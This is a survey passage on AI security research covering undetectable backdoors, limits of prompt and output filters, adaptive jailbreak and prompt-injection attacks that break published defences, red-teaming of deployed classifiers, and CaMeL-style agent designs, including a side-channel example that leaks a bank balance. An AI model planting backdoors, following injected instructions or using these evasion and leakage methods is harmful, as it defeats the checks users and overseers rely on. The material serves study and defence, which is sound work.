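Formally, a backdoor consists of two programs. One takes the place of the honest training program and produces a classifier h̃ together with a key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a similar input x′ that h̃ puts in a different category. Let h be a classifier from the honest program, and let T be a test that labels a classifier "clean" or "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

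$$\Big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=\text{backdoored}]-\Pr[T(h)=\text{backdoored}]\Big|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that, as the key gets longer, the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length. A test that flags every model has a difference of zero, so it detects nothing.

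A black-box tester can only send inputs to the classifier and look at its answers, while a white-box tester also gets the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box tester can also run every black-box test, so hiding a backdoor from white-box testers is strictly harder.

### Testers who can only send queries

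Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add a backdoor to any model and hide it from black-box testers. The method uses digital signatures, which are pieces of data that show who approved a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless an input carries a valid signature, in which case the attacker decides the output.

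A tester who found a single input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature. Forgery is infeasible as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. At a common security level, the best known methods of forgery take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 10²² years at a billion steps per second. Applicants who have bought altered applications cannot make new ones either, because old signatures do not help them forge new ones.

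Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. That would be a good reason to reject the model, but the reader still could not find an input that sets off the backdoor.

### Testers who can read the weights

The 2022 results for white-box testers cover only two simple designs, both with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. The malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one design, detecting the backdoor would mean solving lattice problems, which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it would mean finding a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network, which most researchers believe is infeasible.

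The attacker using the lattice-based backdoor makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use the backdoor too. More seriously, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better. The key in this design therefore gives its holder no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

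### Why a longer search would not help

A more skilled tester is no better at finding an undetectable backdoor. The proof shows how to turn any efficient test that detects it, including tests nobody has invented yet, into an efficient way to forge signatures or solve the lattice problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, neither can be done efficiently, so no efficient amount of querying can certify that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors.

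The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. The digital signatures that protect software updates and online payments depend on the same assumption, so a buyer who doubts it also has reason to doubt their security.

The result also limits how well robustness can be certified. Suppose a training algorithm always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even though every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example. An efficient verifier therefore cannot certify the honest classifiers and reject the backdoored ones, because doing so would detect the backdoor. An efficient verifier that never certifies a non-robust classifier must almost always fail to certify the honest ones too.

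For verifiers that read the weights, this argument applies only to designs with a white-box undetectable backdoor. It also doesn't undermine a successful proof, because a valid certificate rules out any backdoor within its radius around the certified input, whoever trained the network, unless the supplier exploited the verifier's arithmetic as Zombori and colleagues did.

The theorem concerns models that somebody built to deceive, so it gives developers who train their own models no new reason to distrust their tests. Because accidental flaws have no key, anyone who finds one can exploit it. Goldwasser and colleagues also doubt that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor through data poisoning alone, since poisoned data tend to leave statistical traces.

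A buyer could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm. Producing one takes much more work than the training, and it would not expose tampering with the random numbers unless the buyer supplied them or several parties generated them together. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent does not change it. But a buyer who saw that further training had no effect would have reason to be suspicious.

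### Backdoors in larger networks

In 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box results to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some conditions on the later layers. Their backdoor lets the key holder change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which is the opposite of what a backdoor usually does. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could tell whether a network has this backdoor only slightly better than by guessing.

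Such a tester could search for pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, but finding one would not show that anyone had planted it, because honest networks of this design contain such pairs too. Nobody can find these pairs efficiently, so the malicious trainer's advantage is knowing one from the start.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) target ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They prove that if sparse PCA, a standard statistical problem, is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one with random noise added to its weights. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Across all their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. But accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage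 points, and a drop at the upper end would be a clue to a buyer who knew the original's accuracy.

For language models, a 2024 method hides the backdoor by obfuscating part of the program, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to people washing their hands without being able to see the germs.

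Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers modulo N and that the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). The supplied model f̃ is wrong on 15% of inputs, and the attacker chose which ones. To get an answer for an input x*, the buyer picks a random number u and computes

$$\tilde f(u)+\tilde f(x^*-u).$$

Taken separately, u and x* − u are each equally likely to be any number. Each therefore has a 15% chance of getting a wrong answer, no matter which inputs the attacker corrupted, and the sum of the two answers is right at least 70% of the time. If the buyer repeats this 51 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is at most about 0.14%. Corrupting the answer for x* does not help the attacker, because the buyer does not rely on that answer.

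With real-valued inputs, the buyer instead queries random points on a line through x* and extrapolates. The number of queries does not depend on the number of features, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are features. But small errors in the model's predictions can grow in proportion to the number of features. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

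The methods need the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The main security assumption is that the correct answers nearly follow a rule of a known, simple type. Nobody knows such a rule for recognising cats in photographs. The proofs also require inputs spread evenly over a known region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. Removal must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or the buyer would have no use for the supplied one.

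Randomized smoothing is no substitute, because its queries all lie close to x*, and a malicious trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering average accuracy.

Backdoor removal cannot work for every kind of model. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors with randomly chosen triggers. If the attacker and defender both have unlimited computing power, defending against these backdoors is as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to conceal how a program works.

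### Limits on filtering prompts and outputs

Developers often place one filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts and another behind it to block harmful answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models defeat such filters. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many processors.

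The theorem on prompts shows that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a malicious language model to which harmful requests can be sent in disguise. No filter much faster than the model can distinguish the disguised requests from the innocent prompts, because the model has time to solve the puzzle that hides the request and the filter does not. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, even a slower filter fails as long as it is efficient in the cryptographic sense.

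Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because its owner could use the filter in place of the model and would also have to make sure the filter was safe. But a developer might still choose to use such a filter, and the main theorem does not rule it out.

The theorem on outputs covers filters that take longer to run than the model, but it requires the stranger assumption that an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden message no efficient program can extract. It is hard to think of a real harm that works this way. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Such a recommendation may well be difficult to spot, but the theorem does not show that it is.

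Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which show only that filters fail for certain models. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, note that the result doesn't show that an honestly trained model already in use is open to attack. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main theorem is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, as in 2016, when an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

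*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows a different limit, which applies even if the model is not malicious. If a model can output any text, an error-free filter exists only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output is in the set. Some rules about what code does when it runs fail this condition, and every filter for those rules makes infinitely many mistakes. The mistakes might still be very rare in practice, and the paper states that its results do not show that filters are ineffective. Real systems also limit the length of their outputs, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite and therefore decidable in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time.

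A defender can also sometimes resist an attacker who has more computing power. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that for one task similar to text generation, in which the answer is more than a category label, no attacker with a computing budget of about S can fool every defender with a budget of about √S.

### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to judge whether an output is harmful. Zamir was also one of the four researchers behind the 2022 backdoor proof. Their method combines k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones:

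1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to generate that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with a probability equal to the result.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

With consensus sampling, the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. For example, R might be 10, with two safe models and one backdoored model. When the trigger appears, the backdoored model always gives a harmful answer, and each safe model does so one time in a million. Choosing a model at random would produce harm about a third of the time, but consensus sampling limits this to one time in 100,000. The attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models to escape this bound.

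The main practical problem is that safe models often word their answers differently, so each gives the other's answer a low probability and the method frequently returns nothing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tries to identify and exclude the unsafe models. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. Backdoors could have this problem too if they come from shared training data. Developers who train on the same public web pages might all pick up the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their models would then give the same harmful answer.

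## Language model defences under adaptive attack

Language models are exposed to jailbreaks and prompt injection even without a planted backdoor, and nearly all the evidence for defences against these attacks comes from tests. Many designers test their defences with a fixed list of attack prompts that worked on earlier models. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier that year, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

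### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate models that look for attacks in what the main model reads or writes.
- Secret-knowledge defences depend on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check.

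In every attack, the attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works, and uses the most promising attempts to propose better ones. The four families of attack differ in how they generate proposals. Gradient methods calculate which replacement words would raise the score. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding high scores. Search methods ask a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far. In the fourth family, people write the attacks. More than 500 people joined an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge.

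The table shows results for the search attack, which had up to 800 tries at each task in AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles simulated office messages and travel plans. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection.

| Defence | Model | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
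|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, a hidden check | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| None | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |

Spotlighting's 1% is due more to the model than to the defence, since the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on MetaSecAlign alone. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a designer who tested there would have seen a perfect score even without a defence. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

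MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a dummy request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the text the agent was reading and not from the user. On a Llama model, the search got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about this check. Given a full description of MELON, the search quickly found injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

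GPT-5 Mini was the main exception to the 90% figure, with attack success rates from 47% to 81% depending on the defence. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but did not test this. They also left out defences that restrict what an agent may do, because such defences would by design block most of the attacks in their sample.

### Why text is harder to test than images

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label and the change to the image is within the radius r. Projected gradient descent finds such changes with little compute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that testers of language models have neither such a clear test for success nor such an efficient attack.

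Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, so testers usually have another language model grade it. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that fools the model can also fool the judge, which then records the attack as a failure. If a designer builds the same judge into the defence, the defence blocks every answer the judge would mark as harmful and gets a perfect score.

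Automatic search is weaker on text than on images. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, and changing one word can alter the model's answer unpredictably. One standard gradient attack makes 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to produce a 20-token suffix. People often do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human competitors and an automatic search attempted the same 29 scenarios. The competitors together beat all 29, and the search beat 69%. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

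An automatic attack may fail because of a problem with the attack rather than the strength of the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence for AI agents, tried an attack that learns from its partial successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack had no partial successes to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

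Rando and colleagues see a deeper problem for proofs, which is that a language model's attacker may write anything, so a proof has no obvious set of inputs to cover. Research on images had an agreed limit on the attacker. They see "little hope" of principled defences under these conditions and suggest working on narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. They also report an opposing view that jailbreaks are simpler in one respect, because a language model should never give out certain information in any context, while an image classifier must be able to give every label in the right circumstances.

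### Fixed and adaptive tests in 2026

Fixed tests can overstate some defences more than others, so they may not show which one to choose. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives an example. On a Llama model, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 8.0% of the time against a self-reminder, which restates the model's safety obligations, and 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting, a difference well within chance. An adaptive attacker succeeded 16.3% of the time against the self-reminder and 31.3% against Spotlighting. Adaptive attacks on the paper's own layered defence succeeded 11.7% of the time on Llama, but 45.0% on a Qwen model.

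The gap is often larger for prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each defence, and found that average success on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), the attacker could see only whether each attempt succeeded and did not know which defence it faced, but success against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini still rose from 0% to 28.0%. Five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attack on that model, and the only one that also worked against the adaptive attack restricts the agent's actions. Attacks worked best when the user's request let the content the agent read determine its actions, which is how people often use agents.

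Real attacks show the same pattern. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites. The ones they tested on agents succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When a program revised them using the agents' responses, the average success rate rose to 78.79%. Some models detected an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

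*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested agents that read web pages partly or wholly from screenshots. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to adjust a pop-up. The average attack success rate was 91.87% across ten defences for one type of agent and 91.99% across 11 for the other. The harmful link was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so these rates are partly due to some defences having no access to the link.

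*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark in which attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first message and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds to adapt. Repetition alone could explain much of this increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. The comparison of models is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar average attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%, so an attacker who knows this will choose that scenario against Opus.

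*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence held, a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate against that particular attacker below one in 5,000. The task suited the filter, because a program can search for a known secret but has no exact test for harmful advice.

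### Red-teaming deployed classifiers

The best empirical evidence comes from long red-teaming campaigns, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors. In the final version, a small probe monitors the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of requests.

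Red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer all eight test questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
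| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final version. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. Each of the other systems had at least one high-risk flaw that took less time to find.

This is far more testing than most defences get, but the ranking is less certain than the last column suggests. If the original and final versions had the same underlying rate of flaws, the final version would still get at most one of the 14 flaws by chance about 15% of the time. The results also depend on who makes the attempts. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found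 some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Their main claim is that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours and attempts. A later attack cannot make this claim false, because it describes only what happened in the tests. They also acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust. Their broader conclusion, that the classifiers are effective safeguards, also requires assuming that real attackers will be no more capable or persistent than the red-teamers.

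If security is measured by the effort an attack takes, a defence that requires 30 hours of skilled work to break still provides some protection. Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that had evaded the original design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against confusing this kind of protection with the difficulty of breaking a cipher, because an attacker can rent a few days of computing time.

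### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer may test a language model on a thousand prompts before the model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the smaller sample to predict failures at the larger scale. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a pass or a fail because it shows how close the model came to failing.

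Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues find that it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)\;\approx\;c\,n^{-b},$$

where c and b are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

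Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for a tenfold increase in n, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. It becomes 4.5 for the top one in 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for the top one in 100,000. A developer who expects 100,000 such prompts should therefore expect the worst of them to produce harm about once in 2,400 tries, even if the test produced none.

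In experiments with prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 prompts would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated it, which is the dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

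This is a real advance on counting failures, but it still describes only typical behaviour. It assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an attacker who tries different wordings can quickly achieve a higher success rate than forecast.

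Red-teaming can find a prompt that causes a failure, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this does not show how often the failure occurs. Newer methods estimate the probability of a particular rare output directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents these methods as a complement to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

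### Certificates for prompts

A few researchers have tried to prove that a defence stops jailbreaks. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, studied attackers who add tokens to a harmful request, often a string of apparent gibberish at the end. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. Delete the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
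2. Run a safety filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, whatever those tokens are, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The method therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. On a standard set, it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. A filter that rejected every prompt would also score 100%, so these figures must be read alongside the accuracy on safe prompts, which was 97% and 98% respectively for suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

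Suffixes of up to 20 tokens need only 21 checks. Tokens scattered through the prompt need far more, because the method has to try every combination of deletions. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to five scattered additions, that is about 79 million checks.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the voting idea from randomized smoothing. They make N copies of a prompt, change some characters at random in each, and run the model on all of them. If most of the answers are harmless, the user gets one of the harmless ones. With s for the chance that a single altered copy gets a harmless answer, the attack fails with probability

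$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,s^{t}(1-s)^{N-t}.$$

One defence runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are safe. If each of ten copies independently has probability s of giving a safe response, and a tie counts as safe, the vote gives a safe result 99.4% of the time for s = 0.8. For s = 0.3 it does so only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy, so voting can make things worse when most altered copies still produce harmful responses.

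To calculate s, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Gibberish suffixes are fragile. Changing 10% of their characters cut one attack's success rate to below 1%. But unlike Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images, Robey and colleagues' theorem assumes a weakness in the attack. An attacker can look for a prompt without that weakness, so the result is not an upper bound on what attackers can do. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds exactly, because success declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks, which makes the guarantee more realistic but partly empirical.

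Both certificates assume an attacker who starts with a recognisable harmful request and adds something to it. Kumar and colleagues note that these changes need not be imperceptible, since the attacker writes the prompt and has nobody to hide them from. But their limit on added tokens is open to Gilmer and colleagues' objection about spammers, because an attacker can write a fluent prompt from scratch instead of adding a suffix. This works on ordinary models and doesn't need the specially built ones that Ball and colleagues' impossibility proofs rely on.

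Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried 100 such prompts, mostly from public sources, on six models. On average, 13.33% succeeded with no defence, 13.16% with erase-and-check and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt made no difference.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, but their evidence is weak. On one model, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, which can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model more willing to answer. That increase must come from chance or from the way they ran the defence, and smaller differences in their results could have the same cause.

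The failures do not contradict either certificate, because these prompts had no harmful suffix to erase or scramble. A certificate that covered them would have to limit the filter's errors over every possible wording of a harmful request, and nobody has precisely described that set.

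## AI agents built to limit what injected instructions can do

A developer who cannot prove that a language model will ignore injected instructions can still limit the damage when it follows them. An AI agent acts only through tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. Ordinary software carries out each call and can refuse it, whatever the model outputs. Unlike harmful prompts, tool calls are easy to describe exactly because each has a name and a few arguments, so a developer can write exact rules for them and try to prove that the software enforces those rules.

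### One email task in CaMeL

A leading example is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program called the plan.
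2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their records, and allows or blocks the call.

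Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails on a team mailing list and send the summary to manager@example.com, who is on the list. The plan might be:

```
emails = read_emails(list="team", number=3)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)
```

Suppose also that the policy for sending email requires the address to come from the user and the recipient to be allowed to read everything the message is based on. Both conditions hold here, so the agent sends the summary.

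Suppose one of the three emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads this email in the same conversation in which it chooses its tool calls, so it may follow the instruction. In CaMeL, the planning model has already written the plan and never receives the email. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tool for forwarding anything. At worst, it can return a false or empty summary, which the interpreter then sends to the manager.

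The attacker has a better chance if the user asks the agent to send the summary to Bob, whose address is somewhere in the emails. The quarantined model then has to find the address, and the attacker can write an email that gives their own address as Bob's. The plan is still correct, but the address it uses is wrong. The policy blocks the message because the record shows that the address came from an email, so it would also block the message if the address really were Bob's.

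### The guarantee and its gaps

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that the agent makes only tool calls that appear in the plan, and only when the policy allows them, whatever the untrusted text contains and however the quarantined model responds. The guarantee does not cover whether the contents of a permitted call are true, so a false summary does not violate it.

How much the guarantee protects the agent depends on the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file. An attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded with the policy checks switched off.

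A mistake in the policy can also let an attack through. *SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

Finally, the interpreter must track every way in which one value can influence another. CaMeL has no theorem showing that it does, and Garby and colleagues found cases that it misses. In one of them, the plan reveals whether a bank balance is high:

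1. Set `tmp` and `rich` to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, send the attacker an email.

If the balance is high, the second step sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL marks it as secret. The third step then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and unmarked, and the policy allows the email. If the balance is low, no email is sent. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high, even though CaMeL would have blocked an email that depended directly on that condition.

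An attacker who controls only an email would still have to get the planning model to write such a plan. This is hard but might be possible, because CaMeL sends the planning model censored error messages when a plan fails. Repeated attempts could also reveal a secret one bit at a time, because whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, and CaMeL does not track this information between attempts. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into fixed text.

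CaMeL's designers had already found side channels, which are ways to learn secrets from how a system behaves instead of from what it sends. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers demonstrated two, one of which relies on the attacker triggering an error.

### Proofs about information flow

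The strictest standard for such systems is noninterference. For secrets, it means that two runs differing only in secret data look the same to an outside observer. For untrusted text, it means that changing the text cannot change anything the system marks as trusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tracking in FIDES, an agent from Microsoft, can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker standard than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying secret data into a place the attacker can see, but the attacker may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this because full noninterference would rule out almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

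Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in data hidden from the observer, and let d₁ and d₂ be their chances of never finishing. The statistical distance Δ between what the observer sees in the two cases, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ, satisfies

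$$\Delta \le \frac{d_1+d_2}{2}.$$

If the two runs have a 2% and a 4% chance of not finishing, the distance is at most 0.03. If both runs always finish, the observer sees no difference. The proof is machine-checked in Lean. The interpreter in the proof is the same program that calls the language model, which avoids much of the usual risk that the proof describes one program and the user runs another. The theorem still assumes that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly.

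The language also has an `endorse` command that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Endorsing a value gives up protection against whoever wrote it, but Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot expose secrets.

Noninterference also forbids some leaks that users want. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests reveals to strangers when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never follows injected instructions. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the reference agent. An injection that makes the assistant send its user's calendar passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same thing, but an injection that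 makes it send a password reset code fails.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that takes tools away from the agent. Any plan is relatively secure if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence has permanently removed every tool an injection could call. If the agent instead reads an email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, an instruction injected in the email can make it send the secret.

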